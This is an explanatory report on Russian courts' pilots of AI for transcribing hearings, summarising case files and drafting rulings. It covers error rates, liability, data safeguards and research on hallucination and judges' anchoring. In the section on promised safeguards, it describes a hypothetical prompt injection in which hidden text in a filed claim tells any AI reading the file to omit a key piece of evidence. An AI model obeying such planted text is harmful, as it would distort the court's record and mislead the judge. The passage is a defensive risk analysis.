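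A party would do better to attack the ruling, because it then does not have to prove anything about the software. If the reasons never mention the engineer's letter, the customer can argue that the court ignored evidence or rejected it without explanation.

This works only if the ruling contains reasons. In civil cases, justices of the peace may leave them out unless a party asks for them in time. A party who was in court when the justice announced the result has three days to ask. So the most useful check on an AI-assisted ruling is optional in these courts, whose workload is the main argument for AI. A party who doesn't know that software prepared the case also has less reason to ask.

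### Who answers for an error

Kunev said that the judge bears full responsibility for the content of the ruling. This does not mean that the injured party gets compensation.

If the draft changes the contract's penalty from 0.1% a day to 1% and the judge signs it, the customer owes 1,200,000 roubles instead of 120,000. An appeal can correct this, but a customer who misses the deadline and cannot get it restored has little recourse. The state compensates people for unlawful convictions and detention regardless of fault. For other harm caused in the administration of justice, Article 1070 of the Civil Code generally allows compensation only if a criminal court has established the judge's guilt. Issuing an unjust ruling is a crime only if the judge knew it was unjust, so a judge who simply overlooked the decimal error would not be guilty of it.

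Disciplinary bodies can act against a judge who is grossly careless, but under the Constitutional Court's case law an ordinary judicial error is not enough to justify discipline. Once AI drafts are common, it will matter a good deal whether signing one unread is an ordinary error or gross carelessness. The log could help answer that, for instance if it records that a judge opened a 40-page draft and approved it a minute later.

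The developer is even harder to hold liable, since the losing party has no contract with it. The Supreme Court is examining liability for AI, but mainly in disputes that don't involve the courts' own use of it. In May it announced a nationwide review of lower-court rulings on damages, copyright, deepfakes and chatbot scams, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026). Guidance from that review might help someone sue a company over its chatbot, but the customer in the warehouse case would still need someone to notice the decimal-point error in time to appeal.

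## What have Russian courts tested so far, and on what systems?

Russian courts have tested speech recognition on thousands of hours of hearings. They have reportedly had software with drafting and evidence-checking functions since at least the spring of 2026, but no results for those functions were public by early December. The tool for summarising the parties' arguments was still a plan in late October.

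The main trial began on 6 May 2026 in ten regions, with a system called UNICA-AI, according to Piter.tv's *В судах Петербурга начали тестировать искусственный интеллект для подготовки протоколов* (2026), which draws on a local business newspaper. The regions were St Petersburg, Karelia, and the Amur, Vologda, Ulyanovsk, Irkutsk, Leningrad, Tambov, Belgorod and Moscow regions. The courts transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio in the first stage, according to the Judicial Department, as reported in *Робот приходит в суд* (Никифоров, 2026), an article in the newspaper Санкт-Петербургские ведомости.

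The 6,900 hours of audio average about seven hours per region per working day, since the first stage lasted at most about 100 working days before the second began in early October. One busy courtroom produces roughly that much, and St Petersburg alone has more than 20 district courts. The total may also count some recordings more than once, because the courts were comparing several Russian transcription platforms and could have run the same hearing through each. Still, 6,900 hours is enough to expose the software to many voices, accents and bad microphones.

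The second stage added Udmurtia, Chuvashia, Dagestan, the Altai and Krasnodar territories, and the Orenburg, Kemerovo, Ivanovo and Tyumen regions. It also added Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014 and most countries regard as Ukrainian. The official count of 21 regions includes both.

On a visit to China in October, Krasnov said the trials covered more than 20 regions, including Moscow, according to Верпета (2026), in *Проработка моделей ИИ идет в судах уже более 20 регионов РФ*. But the city of Moscow is not one of the 21. He may have been counting the capital's own court software, which is older than the national trial.

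### The missing error rate

The only published figure for time saved comes from St Petersburg, where the head of the city courts' press service said that transcribing a hearing record used to take around an hour and now takes 15 to 20 minutes if a basic outline of the record already exists. Her estimate appears in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia's AI Integration in Criminal Justice* (2026), the most detailed survey of the subject from outside Russia.

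A saving of 40 to 45 minutes per record would be substantial. But it is unclear how many records the estimate is based on, how long the hearings were, or whether the 15 to 20 minutes include checking the text against the recording. Someone also has to write the skeleton, presumably during the hearing.

The 6,900-hour figure came without an error rate. Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At 100 words a minute, the trial covered about 41 million words, so even an excellent rate of 1% would mean more than 400,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but some could change the meaning of testimony. If the site manager in the warehouse dispute gives a 200-word answer and the software drops only the *ne* that makes it a denial, the transcript reverses his testimony with an error rate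 of 0.5% for that answer. The courts would therefore need to count mistakes in negations, dates, sums and names separately.

These mistakes matter because, according to Piter.tv, Russian trial and appeal courts consult the written record instead of the audio when procedural questions come up. The lawyer Maksim Bykovskikh told the outlet that AI could help capture testimony accurately, particularly when a witness later changes it, but that people must check the transcript carefully.

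The St Petersburg courts said they were satisfied with the software and sent their first conclusions to the Judicial Department. Neither the courts nor the department has published them, and no outside body is known to have evaluated the trial. An evaluation would take little work. Two people could independently type out a random 20 hours of the recordings word for word, and a third could compare the result with the software's text. Comparing the software's drafts with the signed records would take even less work but be less informative, because secretaries shorten and tidy what people said, and those edits would look like the software's errors.

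### Summaries and evidence analysis

Besides transcribing, UNICA-AI can draft procedural documents, read handwriting, check evidence and analyse parole requests, according to Piter.tv. If that is accurate, courts in ten regions had software for evidence work four months before Krasnov signed the Concept. But there is no account of a judge using the evidence function on a real file. The parole function deserves more attention, because early release depends largely on how a court judges a prisoner's conduct, and "analysing" a request could mean anything from extracting dates to recommending a decision.

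Some of the evidence that judges already use these tools is weaker than it first appears. According to RAPSI, Krasnov said in June, on a visit to Belarus, that the programs on trial "will" free secretaries from hours of transcription and "will" let judges analyse cases and check rulings against the Supreme Court's legal positions. Санкт-Петербургские ведомости reprinted the quotation in the autumn, and in October the government newspaper Российская газета summarised that article in the present tense. Judges in the pilot courts may well have been checking rulings this way by October, but Krasnov's statement does not show that they were.

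Later statements also suggest that the project was at an early stage. In late October Kunev said the courts would get the tool for summarising arguments and finding contradictions. The prototypes the Supreme Court showed at AI Journey on 1 December also included tools to help citizens apply to court and to automate routine operations. The court's press service told RAPSI what the prototypes were for but gave no test results.

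Individual courts have gone further than the national trial. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says AI helps judges in the Supreme Court of the Komi Republic and the Vologda Regional Court to search for legislation, compare documents and find possible reasons for upholding or overturning a decision. This last function comes much closer to the verdict than listing conflicting dates does, because it can give the judge most of an argument. The institute also cites reports that the Vologda court uses AI to draft decisions, but it gives no figures for how many drafts the court has produced or how much of them judges changed.

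In May 2025, the chairman of the Council of Judges, the judiciary's self-governing body, said that 35% of Russian courts used AI. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "used", because a court with one transcription program and a court that drafts rulings with a language model would both count.

Defendants had begun to suspect AI in rulings before the national AI trial started. In a case that the Fourth Cassation Court decided in March 2026, lawyers for two police officers convicted of bribery argued that software had written parts of the judgment, and submitted a linguistic report that pointed to mechanical insertion of text. The court found no evidence of "robotised justice" and added that the law does not forbid technical tools in drafting, as long as the court itself makes the decision. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reads this and similar cases as consistent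 approval of AI-assisted drafting. That seems too strong, since this court did not find that anyone had used AI, though its remark about drafting tools suggests how it would treat a case in which a judge admitted using it.

### Older tools in Moscow and the regions

Olga Tisen, rector of the state university that trains judges, told Санкт-Петербургские ведомости that some courts had used AI for several years and that Moscow's justices of the peace had achieved the best results. The Moscow entries in the table come from her account and the newspaper's, and the other entries come from the Oxford survey.

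| When | Where | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Moscow justices of the peace | Makes audio and video records of hearings |
| 2020 | Moscow justices of the peace | Keeps track of fines |
| 2021 | Moscow justices of the peace | Builds draft documents from the parties' papers |
| 2023 | Moscow justices of the peace | Works as a voice assistant |
| 2024 | Moscow justices of the peace | Drafts documents in administrative cases and at the enforcement stage, and prepares case covers and inventories |
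| 2024 | 230 districts of justices of the peace in the Rostov region | Transcribes hearings for the official record (a trial) |
| By July 2026 | Amur region | NeuroMagis enters details from offence reports into the court's system. Magis registers cases and drafts some documents |
| By July 2026 | Sakhalin region | Transcribes hearings, highlights key points and drafts the record (a trial) |

Much of this is ordinary automation. Recording a hearing and tracking fines don't require AI, and the voice assistant is the only system the newspaper specifically calls AI. Another Moscow program changes the endings of people's names, which in Russian depend on the name's role in the sentence, and fixed rules can handle most of these changes.

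The 2021 document builder is the closest of the Moscow tools to the planned summaries. It copies the parties' details, the claim and each side's position from their filings into the draft, so that court staff do not have to retype them. Because it only copies, it cannot invent a payment deadline or shorten a 40-page response. A language model can shorten the response by writing new text, but that text may misstate it. Years of success with the Moscow builder would therefore be little evidence of how well the new assistants will work, even if the Moscow courts had published figures on it.

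Like the national programme, the Rostov trial began with speech recognition and was then meant to add language models that could produce reports from long texts.

### The models and Sber

Krasnov has said that four large language models are on trial in the regions and five are in use at the Supreme Court, but he has not named them. He gave the second figure on 29 September, at a meeting with Azerbaijan's prosecutor general, RAPSI reported. РИА Новости repeated it on 1 December, also without naming the models. He did not explain what the court uses the five models for, so they could include one that helps the press service with translations as well as one that reads appeals.

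Accounts of the national trial name only one product, UNICA-AI, and do not identify its developer or the language model or models it runs on. This makes outside testing very difficult. If the court named the models and the developers allowed access, researchers could test the same models on invented case files, without any confidential documents, and measure how often the summaries were wrong.

Sber, the state-controlled bank and technology company, is the supplier most visibly connected with the courts. At AI Journey in November 2025, Sber and the Amur region's justice ministry presented an assistant for people applying to justices of the peace, according to www1.ru's *First AI Assistant for Appeals to Justices of the Peace* (2025). The assistant runs on GigaChat, Sber's language model. It advises users on filing documents, reports case status and can write a statement of claim from photographs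 of the user's papers. A companion system, GigaLegal, uses current legislation to answer questions on matters such as alimony and debt. Sber forecast at the launch that the assistant would be able to handle up to 90% of requests, but gave no count of the requests it had handled correctly.

On 28 October 2026, Krasnov, Supreme Court judges and heads of lower courts attended a session on AI at Sberbank's Corporate University, where the bank's head, German Gref, spoke. Sber's experts explained how government bodies use AI agents, and court employees tried out AI products for their work, the Supreme Court reported. Five weeks later, the court showed its prototypes at Sber's conference.

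All this makes Sber a likely supplier, especially as few Russian companies build large language models, but it does not prove that GigaChat is one of the four models or the five. Whether courts use GigaChat matters because Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and regularly sues borrowers. If GigaChat summarised the file in such a case, the judge would get a summary of the borrower's arguments from software built by the other side. The borrower could reasonably object even if the software were unbiased, but only if they knew which model the court had used.

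The requirement to use "Russian technology" is also looser than it sounds. The general AI law that took effect on 1 September distinguishes "sovereign" models, which Russian companies must develop from start to finish, from "national" ones, which may contain foreign components. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the government will decide when organisations may use only these two kinds. Krasnov has called the programs in the trial "domestic", which could describe either kind. A national model could presumably build on an openly released foreign one. The courts would then keep control of the software but depend on foreign developers for improvements.

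### From Pravosudie to Digital Justice

Тюлюбаева reported in September that the trial is meant to become part of Digital Justice. Russians already have verified accounts on Gosuslugi, the state services portal, so the planned connection to it could let a court confirm who filed a claim and send notices to an account the person already checks. For the assistants, the main benefit would be that files arrive in digital form and in a predictable order, since a model can't summarise a document that exists only on paper.

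The courts had still not moved to Digital Justice in late November. Unless the new system reaches the whole country by the second quarter of 2027, the assistants will have to start on the old one.

The old system is GAS Pravosudie, the state automated system that courts use to exchange electronic documents, run their websites and store their decisions. On the morning of 7 October 2024, court websites on its sudrf.ru domain stopped working, along with the sites of Pravosudie and the Judicial Department. The independent Russian outlet Mediazona reported the failure, according to Ukrinform's *Websites of Russian courts, Judicial Department down*. Many of the sites stayed down for weeks.

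Perepechko reported in *Babelʼs sources* that, according to sources in Ukrainian military intelligence, its specialists carried out the attack with a hacker group and obtained users' personal data. The claim about personal data is uncertain because unnamed officials of a country at war have good reason to exaggerate an operation's success.

The damage to the archive is better documented, because the figures come from Russia's own state auditors, the Accounts Chamber. The attack deleted 89 million records, or 33% of the court case archive, according to their report, cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024*. The auditors also found that the websites' external security had last been checked in 2015, nine years before the attack.

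Courts may still hold the original files for the deleted records, but AI tools that search for similar rulings or study trends need the central archive. If the Judicial Department has not restored the missing third, a search could give a misleading picture of how courts usually decide, particularly if the losses were concentrated in certain regions or years. Checks against the Supreme Court's legal positions would be affected much less, because that collection is small and easy to rebuild.

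Ukrinform noted that Moscow's courts, whose websites are on a separate domain, kept working as usual during the 2024 attack. Digital Justice would reduce such separation by joining every service into one system. A single system is convenient for judges and parties, but without strong internal barriers and separate backups, one successful attack could do more damage than the one in 2024.

### The promised safeguards

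In October, Kunev also promised a ban on sending data to public clouds. RAPSI reported that he described this ban, the closed network and the log of users' interactions as planned protections.

Existing law already covers part of this. State bodies must keep the equipment for their information systems in Russia and generally may not use foreign systems over the internet, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Kunev's ban goes further and would also stop a judge from pasting a case file into a public Russian chatbot. Its effect on the Amur assistant is less clear. The assistant receives photographs of people's documents and sends requests through SberCRM, a platform that www1.ru describes as cloud-based. The courts could treat it as a service for citizens that falls outside the rule, although the documents would be just as private as those in a case file.

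A closed network is also not fully closed if it receives claims from Gosuslugi. Suppose the contractor in the warehouse dispute adds a line to his claim, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the file to leave out the engineer's letter. A person wouldn't see the line, but the software would read it as text, and a language model might follow it as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The closed network would not stop it, because the file came in through an approved channel. Developers can strip out hidden text and train models to ignore instructions inside documents, but neither measure is fully reliable. Kunev's reported safeguards deal with data getting out and include none against this risk.

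The log could help investigators find such an attack afterwards if it keeps the document and the model's output as well as the time and the user's name. It would then contain much of the confidential material in the files, so the court would have to protect it as carefully as the files themselves. The court would also have to store it apart from the main system, so that an attacker who deleted the archive could not also delete the log.

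## How reliably can language models summarise a case file?

Language models omit important facts from long case summaries more often than they invent facts, according to the published test closest to the work planned for Russian judges. That test used American lawsuits. No test appears to have measured how well a model summarises a Russian case file, finds contradictions between Russian documents or transcribes a Russian hearing, so most of the evidence comes from other countries.

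*TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, lists two Russian-language legal tests. LegalBench-RU has 846 tasks, all of which were still awaiting expert review in late August. A separate leaderboard ranks models on 30 cases from Russian court practice, but its developers have not published the questions or the reasoning they expect, so outsiders can't tell what a high score means.

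*UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) tests models on 2,000 court decisions from Ukraine, whose language is related to Russian and whose legal system also grew out of Soviet law. One task is to extract every reference to a law. But these are finished decisions of at most 30,000 characters, or about 17 pages, in which a judge has already put the facts in order, whereas an assistant reading a case file has to do that itself.

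### What can go wrong in a summary

The warehouse dispute can illustrate four kinds of error.

| Error | What the summary contains | Why a reader might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The customer had 30 days to pay", although the contract allows 14 | Many contracts do allow 30 days |
| Omission | Nothing about the engineer's letter | Everything else in the summary is accurate |
| Claim restated as fact | "The contractor completed the work on 1 June" | The certificate does give that date |
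| Real source, wrong content | "The engineer confirmed completion on 1 June", with a link to his letter, which gives 11 June | The link opens a real document |

These errors can change the outcome. With 30 days to pay, the customer's payment would be due on 1 July, and the penalty would fall from 120,000 roubles to 88,000.

A simple program could catch the invented deadline by searching the contract for "30 days". It would not flag the sentence about 1 June, which omits "according to the contractor", because that date is in the file. To detect the omission, software has to track who wrote each document and whether the other side disputes it.

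*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for cases in which a model has the right legal material but distorts it. The false sentence about the engineer is an example. Giving the model the correct document therefore does not guarantee a correct summary.

### Tests on long case files

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 by having them summarise 100 American civil rights lawsuits. Legal experts had already summarised each case for a public website, spending one to four hours on each. The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedy sought.

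Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its recall was 55.3%, so it captured little more than half of the listed information in the experts' summaries. Its precision was 66.6%, but fewer than a third of its statements may have been false, because the scoring also penalised correct details that the experts had left out and gave only half marks when one version was more specific than the other. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, which is the main evidence that omission is the bigger problem.

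The models reliably found simple items such as the filing date but often missed rarer ones, including settlements and related cases. They did worse on facts outside the list. About 78% of the experts' summaries contained such facts, and GPT-4.1, the best model at matching them, scored 17.3 out of 100. In the warehouse dispute, the ten days of repairs after 1 June could be such a fact, because no standard checklist would include them but they might explain why the two documents disagree.

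Most models did worse on longer files. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score for precision and recall was about 10% lower on files of 512,000 tokens than on files of roughly 32,000. Length may be a bigger problem with Russian files, because many models split Cyrillic text into more tokens than English. In *UA-Legal-Bench*, Mistral Large 3 uses about three tokens per word of Ukrainian legal text. If Russian is similar, a 5,000-page file with 250 words a page would come to almost four million tokens. The largest models in the American test could take in one million. A model built for Russian would need fewer tokens, but even at 1.5 per word the file would be nearly twice that limit.

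The software would therefore have to work through such a file in parts, which may improve the result. When Dou and colleagues had software go through the documents piece by piece and collect the listed items, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. A court could use the same method by having the assistant answer fixed questions about every document (who wrote it and what claims, dates and sums it contains) before writing a summary. This takes more computing and still depends on someone choosing the right questions.

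Russian courts could not use the strongest models in the test under Kunev's rules, because those models run on their developers' computers or in public clouds. A court can install an open model on its own machines, but the open models scored lower. The best of them, GPT-oss 20B, had a combined score of 52.8 on the list, against 59.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's Gemma 3 27B dropped from 53.8 on the shortest files to 34.1 on the longest. Much of that drop occurred because Gemma could take in only 128,000 tokens. The researchers therefore cut off the end of each document, and the model never received about three quarters of the longest files.

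All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably omit less. Russia's Supreme Court has not named the models it uses, so it is hard to guess how much less they omit.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test, also found omission to be a dominant risk. It tested 13 models with 1,414 true-or-false questions on summarising cases, choosing relevant precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. The researchers used real court decisions to write correct statements and deliberately flawed ones, such as a summary that left out a decisive legal provision. Three Korean lawyers checked the answers. Fewer than 200 of the questions dealt with evidence, so the results for that task are less certain than those for the others.

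In this test the models only had to recognise a flaw in text that somebody else had prepared, not write summaries themselves, and they often failed. That is a reason to doubt the common remedy of having a second model check the first one's summary, since the check adds little if both models overlook the same kind of omission.

Software can instead help a person do the checking. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach with depositions, which are records of sworn testimony given before a trial. It assumes that models will hallucinate, so it focuses on showing the reader what a summary left out and which statements lack support. The citations that Kunev requires would help the reader find unsupported statements, but not omissions.

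### How retrieval changes the errors

Models are especially unreliable when they cite legal sources from memory. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned in their written answers, and judged 66.9% of the mentions of precedents and 14.8% of the mentions of laws to be hallucinations. Misquotations of real sources counted as hallucinations. For the Code of Criminal Procedure, which the models cited least, the rate was 41.4%. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more often than the other models tested.

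Hallucination rates were lower when the researchers gave the models the text of the law. Developers can automate this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides a fixed collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a judge asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the question it sends to the model.

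Giving the model passages found by a search makes it less likely to invent an article number or quotation, because the correct one is in the text it is working from and is therefore a likely continuation. But the search may return a passage that uses similar words about a different question, or miss the one that matters. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may leave out a condition.

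Russian rulings contain the parties' arguments as well as the court's own reasons, and an assistant may confuse the two. Suppose a supplier told the Supreme Court that a signed certificate always proves the completion date, and the court rejected this. If the search returns only the passage containing the supplier's argument, the assistant may quote real words from a real ruling but present them as the Supreme Court's position. Developers could reduce this risk by labelling each passage with the part of the ruling it comes from.

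Legal research tools that use retrieval still make many mistakes. According to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from companies including Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis and found hallucinated content more than 17% of the time. *TriBench-Ko* reports that an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, which tested models without retrieval, found rates of 58–88% on questions about American federal cases. The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of retrieval, although a lower rate with retrieval is what one would expect. Hallucination also varies substantially with the type of legal question, according to *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), so an average can hide large differences.

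A Polish experiment came closer to the drafting that Russia plans. Researchers had Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 write judgments like those of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts, and gave them access to many precedents. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that the models did not invent facts on a large scale. Even with this access, however, they frequently cited statutes that do not exist or applied real provisions to points where they were irrelevant. GPT-4.1's drafts were also nearly indistinguishable in style from a lawyer's, which makes such errors harder to spot. The next section covers whether judges catch them.

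### Finding contradictions

Published figures for contradiction detection are better, but most come from artificial material. *LegalWiz* (2025) generated legal documents, inserted contradictions and measured how well three methods found them. The results below are for contradictions within a single document.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another | Recall 81.6%, precision 37.3% |
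| A large language model | Recall 76.3%, precision 74.4% |
| The two combined | Accuracy 92.0%, combined precision and recall 89.5% |

The combined method would already meet the Concept's 2030 target of more than 90% accuracy, at least on this material. The target is a poor test of the software, though, because it can be met on inserted contradictions, which are often easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually make two sentences conflict directly, whereas a real contradiction can depend on what the parties meant by "completion". The planned Russian tool would also have to compare separate documents, written by different people and sometimes by hand.

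A test on general documents is a useful comparison because people, not software, marked the contradictions. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o had to decide whether a document contradicted itself. In one setting, its recall was 78.7% and its precision 71.8%, but its evidence hit rate, which measures whether it pointed to the right sentence, was only 55.6%. If a warning cites the wrong passage, a judge may reasonably dismiss it even though the file does contain a contradiction.

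That precision would also fall in practice. About half of the test documents contained a contradiction, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged 29.7% of those that did not. If only five of a court's 100 documents contained one, the model would, at the same rates, flag four of the five but also 28 of the other 95, so only one flag in eight would be right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model should do better, but any tool's precision drops when contradictions are rare.

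Suppose a long file contains 20 contradictions, and the tool raises 25 flags, of which 16 are right. Its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and its precision is 16 out of 25, or 64%. A judge who relies on the tool has to check nine false alarms and misses the four contradictions it didn't flag. If each flag takes three minutes to check, the whole list takes an hour and a quarter, still far less time than comparing all the documents by hand.

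The developer can make the tool more sensitive. It might then raise 60 flags and find 19 of the 20 contradictions, which would increase recall to 95% but reduce precision to 32%. The judge would need three hours to check the list, an hour and three quarters more than before, to find three more contradictions. The extra time is worthwhile if one of them shows that a witness could not have been at the scene, but not if all three concern the spelling of a street name. The right setting therefore depends on the type of case, and a court that uses one setting for all cases will waste time in some and miss contradictions in others.

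The court can measure precision easily by asking judges to mark each flag as right or wrong. Measuring recall takes much more work, because somebody has to read the whole file to find what the tool missed. This makes it tempting to publish only the precision figure.

### Transcribing hearings

There is little evidence on speech recognition in court. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of the program WhisperX on police body camera audio with background noise and people talking over each other. Compared with a correct transcript of 484 words, WhisperX got 84 words wrong, added 27 and missed 46, a word error rate of 32.44%. This figure cannot serve as an estimate for Russian courts, because hearings are usually calmer and 484 words is only a few minutes of speech.

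The 46 missing words, nearly one in ten, are still a useful warning, because losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a witness's testimony. The researchers also found that software meant to clean up the speech made the transcript worse, but evening out the volume did not. Courts that buy a transcription system should therefore test it with their own microphones and settings.

*CourtNav* (2026) describes speech recognition made for courtrooms. Its developers adapted the program Whisper to legal vocabulary and call its error rate "acceptable" in noisy conditions. But users speak short commands to find a page in a long document and can confirm or cancel each one before it takes effect, whereas a witness cannot check a transcribed answer this way before it goes into the record.

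### Invented rulings in Russian courts

Russian courts have begun to fine parties who rely on invented case law. In August 2026, the Intellectual Property Court fined Aleksandr Antropov, an entrepreneur from the town of Votkinsk, 5,000 roubles, the business news agency Prime reported. His cassation appeal contained 12 references to case law. Some were to rulings that do not exist, and others attributed conclusions to courts that had never reached them, according to Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel. One reference supposedly gave a legal position of the Supreme Court.

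Antropov's representative called this a technical error in the use of AI. He said that only isolated references were false and that his client had not meant to disrespect the court. The court did not accept this as an excuse.

In a similar case, the commercial court of the West Siberian District imposed a larger fine of 50,000 roubles on a company because its cassation appeal cited rulings that were not in any open database and included made-up quotations, the lawyer Yana Kirillova told Prime. The court treated this as disrespect for justice. Kirillova blamed people who use AI in place of a lawyer. She said a neural network can write a claim that a court will agree to consider, but that this is a long way from winning the case.

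On 9 September, six days after Krasnov signed the Concept, Vedomosti reported that the Supreme Court had advised lawyers to check documents they prepare with AI, because a party's representative had cited a court clarification that AI had generated. According to Zvezda, the Supreme Court's Plenum has also required participants in a case to disclose when they use AI to prepare procedural documents.

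By early December, no Russian judge was known to have cited an AI-invented precedent in a ruling. This is weak evidence that none has. When a party cites a false ruling, both the opponent and the court have reason to look it up, but a judge's own false citation may surface only if somebody appeals. Judges elsewhere have made the mistake. Коммерсантъ, which in July counted up to 827 cases a year worldwide involving AI errors, found hallucinations in documents from judges and prosecutors as well as lawyers and ordinary citizens.

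### Can court AI avoid hallucinating?

RAPSI opened its October report on Kunev's talk by paraphrasing him as saying that AI in court work "will not hallucinate". But the report also quotes him directly as saying that a neural network is not a search engine, and that if it does not find an answer, "it makes one up". He made the more modest and believable claim that the court was planning for this risk from the start.

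Kunev's main safeguard is to have the system work only with verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken legal effect. This keeps out blogs, outdated commentary and other people's AI-generated text, but it also makes the collection small. The Supreme Court has not ruled on every question that reaches a district judge, and Kunev says a model starts to invent answers when a question has none. The system therefore needs to be able to return "nothing found", and the court needs to test how often it does so when that is the right answer.

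Kunev also wants a check that every document the AI cites exists, is reported accurately and answers the question asked. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Software can confirm that a ruling exists by looking up its number, and confirm a direct quotation by searching for the words. A system that blocks every citation that fails the lookup could keep almost all invented rulings away from judges. The lookup would have caught the non-existent rulings in Antropov's appeal.

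It would not have caught the real rulings that he cited with false conclusions. To check those, someone has to read the ruling and work out what the court decided. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) used a citation database to collect 27,949 citations from American legal briefs, but needed a language model to identify the conclusion that each one was supposed to support. A court that automates this part of the check would be using a language model to check a language model's work.

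Checking whether a source answers the question is harder still. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even a real source supports a claim only if it applies to the right jurisdiction, date, type of court and stage of proceedings. For example, the assistant might find a genuine Supreme Court decision approving a lower penalty for a private borrower who never asked for one. That decision would not help the customer in the warehouse dispute, because a business has to ask for a reduction. For draft rulings, Kunev leaves this part of the check to the judge.

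None of this covers the facts of the case. The contract, the certificate and the engineer's letter come from parties who disagree about what happened, not from official sources. A rule that limits the assistant to verified decisions can't apply to a summary of the file, so the main protection there is the link from each statement to a passage in the file.

The file will also contain hallucinations from the parties' chatbots. Nekrasova notes that parties have long used chatbots to prepare their legal positions. If the customer's response relies on an invented ruling, an accurate summary will include that ruling as part of the customer's argument, and a judge in a hurry may assume the court's own system has verified it. The court could prevent this by also running the existence check on the parties' citations and marking any it cannot find.

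## Does a judge who reads an AI summary still decide independently?

An AI summary can shift a reader's opinion, especially if the reader sees it before the material it summarises. But law students who checked court files with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and made fewer mistakes overall than students who worked alone. An assistant could therefore make a judge's decisions more accurate but less independent.

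No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges rule differently after reading an AI summary of a case file. The closest evidence comes from studies of shoppers and law students, and from a large experiment in which judges in Pakistan used a chatbot. The most useful results are about what people do when the software is wrong, because when it is right, a judge who read only the summary will probably issue the same ruling as one who studied the whole file.

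### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first figure or account one sees influence later judgment. Suppose the summary in the warehouse dispute gives the delay as 60 days. A judge who copies that figure into the ruling without checking it shows automation bias. Anchoring can occur even if the judge checks the figure and sees that the customer disputes the completion date, because the judge may still expect the customer to justify every day below 60. Links to the file help against automation bias but help less against anchoring, since the judge has already read the figure before opening the link.

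Professional judges can be subject to anchoring too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites experiments and studies of court records that found it. In one experiment, which Englich and colleagues published in 2006, German legal professionals rolled dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose longer sentences.

Claimants already benefit from anchoring, since the judge sees the 120,000 roubles in the contractor's claim with or without AI. But the judge knows the contractor wants the money, whereas an AI summary looks neutral.

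Courts have much longer experience with software that predicts whether someone will reoffend, and the results are mixed. Officials in Catalonia disagree with their system, RisCanvi, only 3.2% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. American judges have often been less willing to follow such scores. Judges in Virginia departed from them in favour of young defendants and against Black defendants, and the overall imprisonment rate did not fall, according to *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024).

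These studies may understate the influence of a summary. A judge can ignore a risk score and still have all the evidence, but a judge who knows the evidence only from a summary has nothing to check it against.

### Steering a decision without recommending one

A summary can favour the contractor even if every sentence in it is true. It could open with the signed certificate and leave the engineer's letter until the end, give the certificate a paragraph and the letter half a sentence, or omit the ten days of repairs that might explain both dates.

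The best recent evidence on reading order comes from a study of shopping. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, from their Amazon descriptions. Participants then read customer reviews and an AI summary, in random order, and rated the product again after each. The summary had more influence when participants read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When read second, only the reviews could displace the opinion participants had formed from the other source.

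This is partly good news for courts, because it suggests that judges who start with the summary can still change their minds if they then read the file. But the participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Judges who say they use the summary only to find documents may therefore underestimate its influence.

A summary's emphasis can also influence its reader. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none, and the summary also affected which policies they supported. The experiment used deliberately one-sided summaries, whereas a court would ask for a neutral one.

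Asking may not be enough, however. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries by people, and found that the models' summaries often framed events more, presenting them from a particular angle through emphasis and omission. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models writing legal summaries can infer the reader's role from the request and develop a bias that fits it, without being told to. A court could limit this by using the same request for every file, so that the result does not depend on each judge's phrasing.

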